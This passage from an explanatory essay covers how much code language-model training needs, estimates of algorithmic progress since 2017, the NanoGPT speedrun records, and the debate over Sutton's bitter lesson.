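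To run a test like this one, evaluation code loads the questions, extracts the answer from the model's text and checks whether it is right. Developers need the scores to know whether a change helped.

Serving software is longer than nanochat, partly because it has to answer many users at once. A serving program groups their requests so the chip can process them together. It also stores the attention keys and values of each conversation to avoid recomputing them for every new token. These take up a lot of memory, so the program has to select which ones to keep. According to LMSYS, SGLang can also reuse them between requests, which helps when thousands of requests begin with the same instructions.

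Agent software is a further layer of code that calls a model repeatedly, carries out the commands the model writes, such as running a program, and adds the results to the text the model reads next. Nanochat's version is a single file that lets the model run Python code. An agent with access to a company's files also needs code that restricts what it can reach and records what it does.

### Is everything else just efficiency?

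Karpathy wrote at the top of the microgpt file that the file is the complete algorithm and that "Everything else is just efficiency." He meant the algorithm for training and running a GPT, the kind of transformer that OpenAI's language models use, and he made no claim about AGI.

Several tests support him on the mathematics. The llm.c project includes a program that trains a model for ten steps in C and checks that the losses match PyTorch's. Nanochat produces about the same model on one chip as on eight. Larger networks have more layers and some different components, but Karpathy notes that they keep the basic alternation of attention and multilayer perceptrons.

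The remark fits post-training less well. Karpathy argues that reinforcement learning is still training on documents, only ones the model generated. But it also needs a method for scoring answers and a rule for how the scores affect training, and microgpt has neither. Nanochat's gains on GSM8K came from these extra steps and the extra data, and running microgpt's training loop faster on the same text would not have produced those gains.

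Efficiency code also determines how large a model anyone can train. A common rule of thumb for a run's compute is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

For each token, a typical weight is used in one multiplication and one addition in the forward pass, and the backward pass takes about twice as many operations, for a total of about six. The smallest GPT-2 has about 124 million parameters, so training it on 10 billion tokens, as Karpathy did with llm.c, takes about 7.4 × 10^18 operations.

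If plain Python manages 10^7 operations a second, the GPT-2 run would take 7.4 × 10^11 seconds, or about 24,000 years. That speed is probably optimistic. By the same rule, microgpt's run needs about 180 million operations and takes about a minute, which is only 3 million operations a second. At that speed the GPT-2 run would take nearly 80,000 years.

It would also run out of memory. Microgpt creates an object for every addition and multiplication and keeps them all until it has computed the gradients. For one passage of 1,024 tokens, the longest GPT-2 can read at once, it would create about 250 billion objects. At a low estimate of 100 bytes each, they would need 25 terabytes.

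| Code and machine | Time for 124 million weights and 10 billion tokens |
|---|---|
| Plain Python, assuming 10^7 operations a second | about 24,000 years |
| The same, 250 times faster | about 94 years |
| llm.c on a laptop's processor | about 1.6 years |
| llm.c on eight A100 chips | 90 minutes |

Only the last row is a completed run. The factor of 250 comes from a programmer called chanjoongx, who commented under Karpathy's file that a version of microgpt using NumPy and hand-derived gradients ran about that much faster. The 1.6 years is an extrapolation from Karpathy's test of llm.c on a MacBook Pro, which processed 256 tokens in about 1.3 seconds. That test used short passages, and longer ones would take somewhat more time per token. Since microgpt also ran on a MacBook, most of the difference between the first row and the third, a factor of about 15,000, comes from the code and the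 programming language. The further factor of nearly 10,000 between the laptop and the A100s comes mostly from hardware, but achieving it requires code that uses those chips efficiently.

For a model as small as microgpt's, code written for efficiency makes little practical difference and can even slow training. Chanjoongx found that a powerful graphics card was slower than NumPy, because starting each operation on the card took longer than multiplying two 16 × 16 tables of numbers. Training the smallest GPT-2, however, is feasible only with efficient code. At 10^7 operations a second, plain Python would process about 1,200 tokens of training text in a day, or roughly two pages. A developer who had only microgpt would have to train a far smaller model on far less text. That model would be worse at predicting the next word, and it could hold no more information than its few weights and small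 amount of text allowed.

Faster code has also kept lowering the price of a given result. Karpathy used llm.c to train a full-size GPT-2 in 24 hours for $672, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. By March 2026, nanochat could match that model's score on a standard set of tests in about two hours, for about $48. But the largest single improvement on nanochat's list of records, from 2.76 hours to 2.02, came from a change of training data rather than faster code.

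Efficiency also affects the learning algorithm, because developers choose its settings by experiment. Wang describes how Karpathy found a good ratio of training text to model size for nanochat. He trained models of six depths at each of four compute budgets, 24 runs in all, and got the best results at about 10.5 tokens per weight. For quick tests of new ideas he uses runs of about five minutes on eight H100s, and in March 2026 he set AI agents to edit nanochat's training code and run short experiments on their own. Judging by the speed of the 33-hour run, each five-minute test involves about 10^18 operations. In plain Python one test would take about 3,500 years, so nobody could have tuned nanochat this way without the efficiency code.

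## How much of the progress in language models since 2017 came from short code changes?

Most of the changes since 2017 that have reduced the compute needed to train language models take only a few lines of code. On its own, a typical one cuts that compute by less than half. The switch to the transformer and the decision to train on more text for each weight saved far more, and their savings grew as developers used more compute. Short changes have been slow to find. One record in a public speed contest came from about 15 changed lines, after dozens of failed experiments.

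### Compute-equivalent gain

To compare two training methods, researchers ask how much compute each needs to reach the same result. Suppose the old method reaches a certain loss with compute C, and the new method reaches it with

C / f(C).

The number f(C) is the compute-equivalent gain. If the old method takes 10^20 operations and the new one takes 2.5 × 10^19, the gain is 4.

The gain may depend on C. A change that halves the operations needed for every run is scale-invariant. A change whose gain grows with the size of the run is scale-dependent, and a company with a large budget benefits more from it than a student does. The measure covers only the number of operations in training, so it leaves out the benefit of making training less likely to fail, running the same operations faster or teaching a model to follow instructions.

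### The main changes and their size in code

Normalization keeps the numbers inside a network at a usable size. RMSNorm, a common version, divides the numbers in a list by the square root of the average of their squares, which takes one or two lines of code. Developers also moved this step from after each attention or perceptron calculation to before it.

The activation is a step inside the multilayer perceptron. In microgpt, it replaces negative numbers with zero. Some newer programs also square the positive numbers, which takes one more multiplication. Many large models use SwiGLU, which computes a second list of numbers and multiplies the two lists together.

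Position encoding gives the network the order of the tokens. Rotary encoding treats the query and key as sets of arrows and turns each arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position, whereas microgpt adds a list of numbers for each position. If the query's token is at position m and the key's is at position n, the turns are mθ and nθ, and the attention score depends on the difference, (m − n)θ, which reflects how far apart the tokens are. Rotary encoding takes ten or twenty lines of code.

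A mixture of experts replaces a layer's single perceptron with many, called experts, and adds a small router that picks a few of them for each token. According to NVIDIA, DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion for any one token. A simple version for one chip takes several dozen lines. When the experts are on different chips, every such layer has to send each token to its experts and collect the results, in both the forward and backward passes. Much of the difficulty is making that communication fast.

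In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, such as math exercises or programming problems, a program scores the model's answers. The training rule is short, but the tasks and the programs that check them can be any length.

The line counts below are rough and assume that PyTorch supplies the basic operations. Most of the figures for gains come from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which reports its own tests of some changes and takes estimates for others from earlier papers.

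| Change | Rough size in code | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | 1 to 5 lines | Under 2× |
| Activation | 1 to 5 lines | Small |
| Position encoding | 10 to 20 lines | Small |
| Optimizer | 15 to 50 lines | Under 2× for Adam over plain gradient descent |
| Mixture of experts | 30 to 100 lines on one chip | About 2× |
| Tokens per weight | One number | 3.7× at 2023 budgets |
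| Reinforcement learning | 100 to 300 lines, without the tasks | About 10× for reasoning models, by a 2025 estimate from Ho and Berg |

### Testing the 22,000-fold figure

The small gains in this table are hard to reconcile with the best-known estimate of overall progress. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a mathematical model to the published results of hundreds of language models and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7× a year. Over ten years that compounds to about 20,000×, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated a gain of 22,000× for 2012 to 2023.

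The estimate is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which over ten years compounds to a factor of 100 million at the fast end and 340 at the slow end. The method also relies on the models that developers happened to publish. Developers with larger budgets may use better methods, so some gains from compute can be counted as gains from algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill (2025) that correcting for this bias could reduce the estimate about tenfold.

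Gundlach and colleagues, mostly at MIT, trained a small transformer on web text, swapped one modern component at a time for an older one, and measured how much more compute the altered network needed to reach the same loss. Activation functions and position encodings made small differences, and the usual learning-rate schedules made almost none. Normalization and the optimizer mattered more, but each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2.

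The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains, including the gain from replacing the older network design with a transformer, predicted a total of 21.7×, but the researchers measured 7.9× when they made all the changes together. When two changes fix the same problem, the second adds little. For example, normalization and the optimizer can both compensate for gradients of very different sizes. Multiplying the gains claimed in separate papers will therefore tend to overestimate total progress.

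Gundlach and colleagues then included estimates from other papers for changes they had not tested: 2× for mixture of experts, 3× for better data and about 1.6× for better tokenizers. That brings the total to about 76×, which is a factor of about 290 below the 22,000× estimate.

### The two gains that grew with compute

The researchers looked for the missing factor by varying the size of the run. They compared the transformer with an LSTM, the standard recurrent network for language before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size list of numbers as its memory, whereas a transformer can look directly at every earlier token in its window.

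They trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million, and fitted the results to

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α).

Here L is the loss, C is the compute, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that would remain no matter how much compute was used, because the next word in a text is never fully predictable. The exponent α measures how quickly extra compute reduces the rest of the loss. It was 0.093 for a modern transformer, 0.089 for a transformer with the older components, and 0.067 for the LSTM.

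A small difference in the exponents leads to a large difference in compute at large budgets. If we set the two formulas equal and solve for the LSTM's compute, the transformer's advantage grows as its own compute raised to the power (α of the transformer ÷ α of the LSTM) − 1. For the older transformer that power is about 0.33, so every tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the advantage. The measured advantage was 7.9× at a loss of 5.3, which the transformer reaches with about 10^15 operations, and 29× at a loss of 4.4. Extrapolating the curves gives an advantage of about 77× at 2017 budgets and several hundred at 2023 budgets.

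The two transformers, by contrast, had nearly the same exponent, so the many small improvements since 2017 hardly changed how the network responds to more compute.

The comparison between LSTMs and transformers is the best evidence that a short code change can matter a great deal. The two are about equally long, since microgpt's network calculation takes 44 lines and an LSTM's would take a similar number. The largest gain in the study came from replacing a few dozen lines with a few dozen others. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) notes that the scaling curves of LSTMs and transformers do not coincide, and argues that today's curves are no guide to a very different learner. Byrnes expects such a learner to need about a thousandth of the compute that developers used to train language models in 2022, an estimate that rests on his views about how the brain computes. The LSTM comparison supports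 only the weaker claim that one design can gain much more from added compute than another.

The other gain that depends on scale came from a change to the training recipe. Training a network with N weights on D tokens takes about C = 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger network and more text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger network, with N growing as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that N and D should grow about equally. Their recommendation is known as the Chinchilla rule, after the model they trained with it.

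The formulas in Gundlach and colleagues' paper show how much this matters. For a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, Kaplan's rule gives 50 billion weights and 43 billion tokens. The Chinchilla formula gives 5.8 billion weights and about 370 billion tokens. We can put both into the loss formula from the Chinchilla work,

L = 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28 + 1.69,

and get a loss of 2.22 for the first and 2.12 for the second. With the Chinchilla split, a developer could reach 2.22 with 1/3.7 of the compute.

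In code, this is a change to two numbers, but finding it took two years and a large set of training runs. Later researchers traced the mistake in Kaplan's rule to experiments on small models, a failure to count the weights that represent tokens, and a fixed warmup (the period at the start of a run when the learning rate rises). There is also no single right ratio of tokens to weights. The formula above gives about 64 at this budget, the usual summary of Chinchilla is 20, and Karpathy found that 10.5 worked best for nanochat.

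Together, Gundlach and colleagues estimate, the changes they reviewed explain a gain of about 3,360× at 2023 budgets. Because gains multiply, they compare the logarithms:

| Source of the gain | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's split | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| All the scale-invariant changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6× | 12% |
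| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes therefore make up 88% of the reconstructed gain. This total is about 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000×. Better data, tokenizers, many small changes or error could explain the difference.

The main weakness is the extrapolation. At 40 tokens per weight, the largest transformer in the scaling experiments needed about 2 × 10^17 operations, so the figures for 2023 extend the curves by a factor of about 65,000. Changing the gap between the exponents by 25% up or down gives totals between 485× and 35,860×, even if the curves are held to the measured loss at 10^16 operations. Without that constraint, the totals range from 17× to 2.16 million×. The two transitions still account for the majority in all these cases, so the 88% is more reliable than the total. The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM, because researchers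 have spent years learning how to scale transformers and little time on LSTMs. The 3.7× assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule until Chinchilla replaced it, which outsiders can't confirm for many models.

Even on the higher estimate of algorithmic progress, compute contributed more than algorithms did. Gundlach and colleagues report that training compute grew about ten-million-fold over the decade, or seven orders of magnitude, while algorithms contributed a little over four. Compute therefore accounts for more than 60% of the progress on a logarithmic scale. Scale-invariant changes contributed 2.6×, or about 0.4 of an order of magnitude. If most of the algorithmic gain also depended on growing compute, compute mattered even more than that split suggests. The transformer's few dozen lines would have given a gain of only about 8× at 10^15 operations.

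### Progress after 2023

Gundlach and colleagues' study stops in 2023 and covers only pre-training. OpenAI has since published the pre-training loss of its models, which changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and from reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Pre-training has improved again since GPT-5.3.

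The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and dividing text into different units changes the loss. OpenAI also says it had little held-out text to measure with. But if the reading is even roughly right, the changes in the first six rows of the table of code sizes explain little of what users noticed in those years.

Ho and Berg (2025) estimated that the shift from conventional to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, although reasoning models cost much more to run. It is hard to say how much of that gain came from short code. The rule that rewards correct answers would fit on a few pages, but it works only with problems to solve and programs to check the answers.

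### A contest to train GPT-2 faster

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest that records small improvements one by one, with the code for each. Contestants train a network of about 124 million weights, the size of the smallest GPT-2, until its loss on a set of web text called FineWeb falls to 3.28. The fastest time on eight H100 chips wins. Under the rules reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, contestants may not change the stream of training text, and they must do enough runs to show that the average loss is below the target. Karpathy's llm.c set the first time of 45 minutes in May 2024.

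| Date | Time | Main change | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 min | llm.c baseline | |
| June 2024 | 31.4 min | Rotary encoding, tuned learning rate | A few lines and one number |
| October 2024 | 24.9 min | Muon optimizer | 14 lines at its core |
| November 2024 | 5.03 min | FlexAttention, a new PyTorch feature | A switch to library code |
| January 2025 | 2.99 min | Several changes to attention and the optimizer | |
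| March 2026 | 1.43 min | The 77th record | |
| May 2026 | 81.2 s | A learned correction to attention | About 15 lines |
| October 2026 | 6.7 s, claimed | N-gram hints | |

Progress in the NanoGPT speedrun came in bursts. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes a record that stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025 and then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds. The latest step, which is self-reported, is one of the largest reported in the contest. In *N-gram hinted language modeling*, Brunborg (2026) reports cutting the time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 by giving the network hints retrieved using n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive tokens. These hints probably help most when a network is too small, or trains too briefly, to have learned the n-grams, so the gain might shrink in a large model.

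Many of the earlier steps were very small code changes. One record on Brunborg's list, from January 2025, cut the time by 4.8% by changing a single number, lowering a limit on the network's output scores from 30 to 15.

The 77 records up to March 2026 came from 36 contributors and together made training 31 times faster. METR (2026), an organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, used an AI model to help classify the ideas by where they came from and how hard they would have been to think of. Ideas rated shallow or moderate, such as adopting a new library, tuning a setting or adapting a known method, were together worth about 21×, and the deeper ones about 1.5×. Ideas taken directly from existing papers or libraries gave 6.7×, adapted ones 3.0×, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6×. The contestants spent the first months catching up with published research, so only one of the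 first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

The one early invention was Muon, an optimizer that has since spread well beyond the contest. Adam adjusts each weight on its own. Muon instead treats a whole table of weights as a single object. The recent gradients for such a table usually push much harder in some directions than in others, so training in the weak directions is slow. Muon makes all the pushes roughly equal. An exact method exists but is too slow, so Muon applies a simple formula five times, which changes the strength s of each direction to

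3.4445s − 4.775s³ + 2.0315s⁵.

Starting from 0.1, the successive values are 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and 0.71. Starting from 0.01, they are 0.03, 0.12, 0.40, 1.09 and 0.70, so two directions that differed tenfold end up almost equal.

The function that does this has 14 lines. In the contest, Muon needed about two-thirds as much text as Adam to reach the same result, and added less than 2% to the running time. According to METR, the developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it. But the 14 lines have a long history. Keller Jordan, who runs the contest, and his collaborators worked out many of the details by experiment in an earlier contest on image recognition. The repeated formula goes back to a method that Günther Schulz published in 1933. In a 2024 draft, Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse built on a 2018 optimizer called Shampoo and suggested using the formula in an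 optimizer.

Part of the contest's progress carries over to larger models. In October 2024, when the contest code was about three and a half times as fast as the baseline, Jordan enlarged the network to 1.5 billion weights. Training it to match the largest GPT-2 on a standard test cost $233. Karpathy's version cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. Jordan expects some of the tricks not to scale.

### Catching up with an old model

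The contest has a fixed target, so it measures how quickly the compute needed to match an old result falls. That rate can be much higher than the rate at which the best new models become more efficient. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever-larger transformers, all using a mixture of experts. Their efficiency gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, because a transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows with its size, while their gain over an ordinary transformer stays at 2×. Both figures are correct, but only the second measures how much a company's latest methods have improved.

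Gundlach applied the same reasoning to the contest in a blog post, *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*. Much of the speedup came from ideas that were already known, so he spread it over the seven years since GPT-2 and got about 1.6× a year with the data held fixed. His paper gives nearly the same rate, 1.58× a year, for runs of about 10^18 operations. When he also counted better data and better use of it, the total gain rose from about 30× to about 300×, or 2.2× a year, which is closer to Ho and colleagues' estimate.

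The cost of training the largest GPT-2 gives a separate check. Gundlach estimates that it was $43,000 to $50,000 in 2019, and nanochat can now match the model for about $48. Chips became about eleven times cheaper per operation between 2019 and 2024. Adjusted for this, the training cost fell 80-fold to 95-fold in seven years, or about 1.9× a year. That fall comes from data and faster software as well as algorithms, and Gundlach warns that his 2019 estimates could be off by a factor of four.

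Gundlach notes that Ho, who led the 2024 estimate, has since called algorithmic progress the least understood driver of AI advances. Part of the disagreement is over what to measure. Gundlach credits Byrnes with pointing out that data can look much more valuable on a particular test than on a general measure such as loss, so estimates based on test scores may differ from those based on loss.

### What a few lines cost to find

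*modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes in unusual detail the work behind the short change that set the record of May 2026. For a class project, three Yale students tried a couple of dozen groups of changes to the optimizer, attention, activation and training schedule. About a third of the ideas failed on the first run. One, a perceptron half as wide, saved about 13 seconds but missed the target loss by 0.04. Another used shorter passages early in training, which made each step faster, but the software had to recompile whenever the length changed, and this took more time than the shorter passages saved.

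The idea that worked came from a published paper on attention. Part of what attention adds to a token's numbers is information the token already had, and the method subtracts that part. The students' first version took twelve lines and subtracted all of it in three layers, but every run finished just above the target loss. They then let training choose how much each attention head should subtract and extended the method to six layers, which added 36 adjustable numbers in total. The loss improved enough to cut the run from 1,440 steps to 1,410, and the record fell from 81.8 seconds to 81.2.

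The students had to repeat each serious test eight or ten times. Two runs of the same program with different random numbers typically differ in loss by about 0.0014, and the final program beat the old one by only 0.0008 on average, so someone who ran each version once could easily have kept the worse one.

A run in the contest takes little more than a minute, so the students could run a program eight times in about eleven minutes. But the record they beat built on about 80 earlier ones and nearly two years of work, and nobody knows how many attempts failed along the way. AI agents do not yet avoid this problem. Prime Intellect, an AI company, published the logs of about 10,000 runs in which agents searched for faster training recipes, and found that the agents were good at tuning and combining methods but struggled to come up with new ideas.

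Each test costs far more at the scale of the largest models, and small experiments can be misleading. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an improvement whose benefit grows with compute may look modest in a small run, and that some could even make a small model worse. A researcher with eight chips might therefore write a useful change of a few lines and discard it because it showed no gain in a small test.

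## What is the bitter lesson, and how well does the record support it?

The bitter lesson is Rich Sutton's claim that AI methods able to use ever more compute eventually beat methods built on what people know about a problem. It matters for program length because programmers don't have to write down what a machine can learn. The record in games, speech recognition and computer vision supports the claim fairly well, though people built something into every winning system. People disagree about whether language models support it, and Sutton himself has doubts.

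### Sutton's argument

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) starts from the falling price of compute. Available compute seems roughly constant over the few years of a typical research project, so the obvious way to improve a system is to add knowledge, such as rules of thumb about chess. Over a slightly longer period, far more compute becomes available, and methods that can use it outperform the others.

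In principle, researchers could both build in their own knowledge and use methods that improve with compute. Sutton thinks they rarely do, because work on one approach takes time from the other and because researchers become attached to the approach they have invested in. Built-in knowledge also tends to complicate a method in ways that make it harder to scale. He describes a recurring pattern in which building in knowledge helps at first and is satisfying, but progress then levels off and the breakthrough comes from a rival approach that relies on search (trying many possibilities and comparing the results) or learning. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to improve with compute without limit.

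He then argues that developers should build in only the methods that can discover ideas about space, objects and other agents, not the ideas themselves. He says these ideas are endlessly complex because the world they describe is.

The advice is less certain than the history behind it, because a pattern in past research may not continue. Sutton himself called the lesson an empirical observation about one 70-year period when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether it would still apply after AGI (*Richard Sutton*, interview published in September 2025).

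### Four cases, and what people built into the winners

In 1997 a computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching deeply through possible moves. This dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had tried to use human understanding of the game. But the winning computer also depended on human work. Sutton mentions its special hardware and software, and says that learning played little part in it. A search that stops before the end of a game has to score the positions it reaches, and if the program doesn't learn how to score them, people have to write the scoring rules. So deep search beat more elaborate knowledge of chess, but it still used some of that knowledge.

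Go followed about 20 years later, when DeepMind's AlphaGo combined search with learning from games against itself. Such a program learns a value function V, which estimates the chance of winning from a given position. One way to train it is temporal-difference learning, which Sutton developed:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [V(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is a position, s′ is the next one and α is a small step size. When the game ends, the actual result replaces V(s′). If the program rates one position at 50% and the next at 60%, it raises the first estimate slightly, and the rise from 50% to 60% also counts in favor of the move. The rule takes about one line of code. Gerald Tesauro used it in TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the 1990s. Sutton told Patel that AlphaGo was largely a scaled-up TD-Gammon with a new kind of search, although it learned from final results instead of successive estimates.

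DeepMind then removed hand-built parts from its Go programs. AlphaGo had started from records of human games, while its successor AlphaZero learned without any and was stronger. Both programs searched using rules of the game that people had supplied. A later program, MuZero, learned its own model of the game to search with, though people still designed the network and supplied the simulator that ran the games. Patel relayed the philosopher Toby Ord's remark that MuZero was a general framework for training specialists, because each game needed its own training run. Even so, this series is the clearest evidence for the lesson, because the same laboratory removed human knowledge and got a better player.

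In the 1970s, DARPA, the US defense research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants drew on knowledge of words, units of sound and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unobserved states, each producing certain sounds with certain probabilities. According to Sutton, these statistical methods won. The computer estimates the probabilities from recordings, but people typically decide what the states represent and write a dictionary of pronunciations. Deep learning later did better with less built-in knowledge, more compute and much larger training sets.

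Computer vision researchers used to write programs that looked for edges or other features they had designed. Sutton says modern networks use only convolution and certain kinds of invariance. Convolution applies one small table of weights, called a filter, at every position in an image, so a network that learns a pattern in one corner can recognize it anywhere. For a grayscale image of 224 × 224 pixels, or 50,176 numbers, a layer that connected every pixel to each of 50,176 outputs would have 2.5 billion weights. A 3 × 3 filter has nine, and a layer may use a few dozen filters. Convolution is human knowledge about images, and a programmer can add it in a few lines of code.

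Sutton chose these four cases to illustrate his point, so broader samples are useful. Wikipedia's *Bitter lesson* describes two relevant studies. One examined 20 years of papers from CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, and found "a strong adherence" to the lesson's principles. However, what researchers publish may reflect fashion as well as success. The other study compared ways of improving actor-critic methods, in which one part of a system chooses actions and another judges them. General techniques for keeping training stable did significantly better than improvements designed specifically for reinforcement learning. This is closer to a test of the lesson, but it covers only one family of methods.

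The cases also all have a clear measure of success, which AGI may lack. *A Turing Award for deep learning, and a bitter lesson*, an issue of the newsletter Dynamically Typed about the replies to Sutton, relays the argument that the measure matches the goal in speech and vision but may not when the goal is as vague as "solving intelligence".

### What follows for the length of the code

If Sutton is right, a developer doesn't have to write code for each thing the system should know. In the earlier inequality, the world's complexity enters a trained model through its data or experience, D, and the learning algorithm, A, can stay the same length as the model learns more. In Lenat's Cyc, by contrast, people typed in each fact.

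The essay gives no length for A, however, and a general method is not necessarily short. The usual values of the chess pieces (pawn 1, knight and bishop 3, rook 5, queen 9) are human knowledge that fits on one line. NVIDIA's Megatron Core contains no comparable knowledge of any subject, but it needs a great deal of code to spread a training run over thousands of chips. Using more compute can therefore make a program longer.

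The essay also doesn't imply that any simple method will work with enough compute. Testing random programs until one works is simple and general, but it would never find a good 10,000-byte learner. LSTMs and transformers are both general learners of about the same length, but the transformer's advantage grows with compute. The essay would not have helped a researcher in 2016 choose between them.

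Sutton said in 2026 that he had never meant to rule out complicated methods. On the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he said that researchers need "fancy algorithms", as long as they scale with compute. His own research program, the Alberta Plan, has 12 steps. The agent he described to Patel has four parts: a policy that chooses actions, a value function, a perception system, and a model that predicts the consequences of actions.

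Some of the pieces might each take tens of lines of code. One is continual backprop, which trains a network in the ordinary way but keeps adding new units with random weights. Sutton argues that ordinary training uses up the variety in the initial random weights, so a network gradually loses its ability to learn. He also wants each weight to have its own learned step size, so that a new example changes the relevant weights and leaves the rest mostly alone. Nobody knows how many more such ideas a complete agent would need.

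### Brooks's objections

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that the systems Sutton praised still depended on human ingenuity, which developers had only moved elsewhere. For example, people designed convolution, which builds in the assumption that objects can appear anywhere in an image. Brooks thought that making a network learn this for itself would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude.

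Sutton had already said that modern networks build in convolution, so he and Brooks differ less on this point than their titles suggest. A reader replied under Brooks's post that both men were right, because learned filters had beaten hand-designed ones but researchers still needed ways to put knowledge into a network that would exclude wrong solutions without excluding right ones. Convolution mostly does this, which may be why it lasted longer than hand-designed features.

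Brooks also argued that people put knowledge into the labels on training images. He described a network that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45-mph speed limit sign. He wrote that people don't make that mistake because they know stop signs are red and perceive color reliably in different lighting. He thought that collecting enough labeled images to teach this to a network would build in knowledge just as much as programming it directly.

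Human knowledge supplied as labels adds to the data and leaves the learning code unchanged. Labels are easier to produce than code, because a person can label a stop sign without knowing how she recognized it, while a programmer writing a color-perception module has to work out how to recognize colors. Brooks's objection counts strongly against the claim that AI has succeeded without human knowledge, but it doesn't show that the learning program must be long.

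Brooks also objected that training had become too expensive for individuals and even large university departments, that people learn from a handful of examples, and that self-driving cars used about 2,500 watts for computing while a brain uses 20. He added that some computer architects saw the doubling time for compute on a single chip stretching from one year to twenty. Sutton's argument depends mainly on the price of compute continuing to fall. Gundlach estimates that chips became about eleven times cheaper per operation between 2019 and 2024, which implies that the price halved about every 17 months. Brooks's worry about who can afford to train large models has held up better.

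### Is choosing the method a form of knowledge?

Brooks pointed out that people usually have to choose a specific network and training procedure for each problem. In *The Wrong Classroom*, a response to both Brooks and Sutton, Bailey (2019) summarizes Brooks's view as the claim that these choices are what made Sutton's examples work. On this view, the history of AI partly shows that knowledge of how to build learners was more useful than other kinds of human knowledge.

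Sutton told Patel something similar in 2025. He argued that gradient descent will find a solution to the problems it has seen, but nothing in it favors a solution that also works on new ones. When a network does generalize well, he argued, it is because researchers tried different designs until one did. If so, a short program can be the result of a long search by people, and its length is a poor measure of how much they had to learn to write it. The Yale students in the speedrun contest also went through a long search to arrive at about 15 lines.

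### Sutton's doubts about language models

Many AI researchers consider language models the lesson's greatest success, because the models have kept improving as developers added compute. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) writes that researchers at the leading laboratories treat Sutton's essay almost as scripture and found it awkward that Sutton disagreed with this view.

Sutton told Patel that language models use enormous amounts of compute but also build in a lot of human knowledge. He said they can keep improving only "up to the limits of the Internet", and he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. If that happens, language models would be another example of a knowledge-based approach that worked for a while and then lost. In 2026 he told Sequoia Capital that they were both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson.

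Sutton also objects that language models learn what a person would say in a given situation, not what would happen if they acted. A learner with a goal can check whether an action brought it closer to that goal, but predicting text gives a model no such test. Patel replied that models trained to solve math problems do have a goal and had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is more like planning with known rules, whereas an agent has to learn how the physical world works.

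Patel then asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and add learning from experience. Sutton said nothing in principle prevents this, but in practice starting from human knowledge "has always turned out to be bad" because people get locked into it. AlphaGo and AlphaZero are his best example. Since then, though, OpenAI has made much of its progress the way Patel described, by adding post-training and reasoning to models that first learned from human text.

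Sutton calls it a big mistake to use synthetic data to get past the limit on human text, since any program that generates artificial data represents a tiny part of the real world. Khurram Javed, with whom he founded Oak Lab, suggested a practical test to Sequoia, asking who would make the data if all the engineers went on vacation. Sonya Huang, one of the hosts, replied that some new self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation, with good results. Javed agreed that simulation has value, but said that engineers had to keep correcting those simulators, and that he wanted agents to learn their own.

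Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, separates a hard reading of the essay, that scale is all anyone needs, from a soft one, that methods relying on computation have historically beaten methods relying on human knowledge. Language models are hard to place on either reading because they use general methods at great scale but learn from text that people wrote.

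### The era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, also propose an alternative, in which agents learn mainly from data they generate by acting. An agent would learn continuously over months or years, act through software or machines such as laboratory robots, and plan with a model of what its actions will cause. Its rewards would come from measured results, such as exam scores or the strength of a new material. Silver and Sutton argue that human experts who judge actions before seeing their effects can't reward good ideas they fail to recognize.

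Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. Because it began with human proofs, AlphaProof supports Patel's view at least as well as Sutton's.

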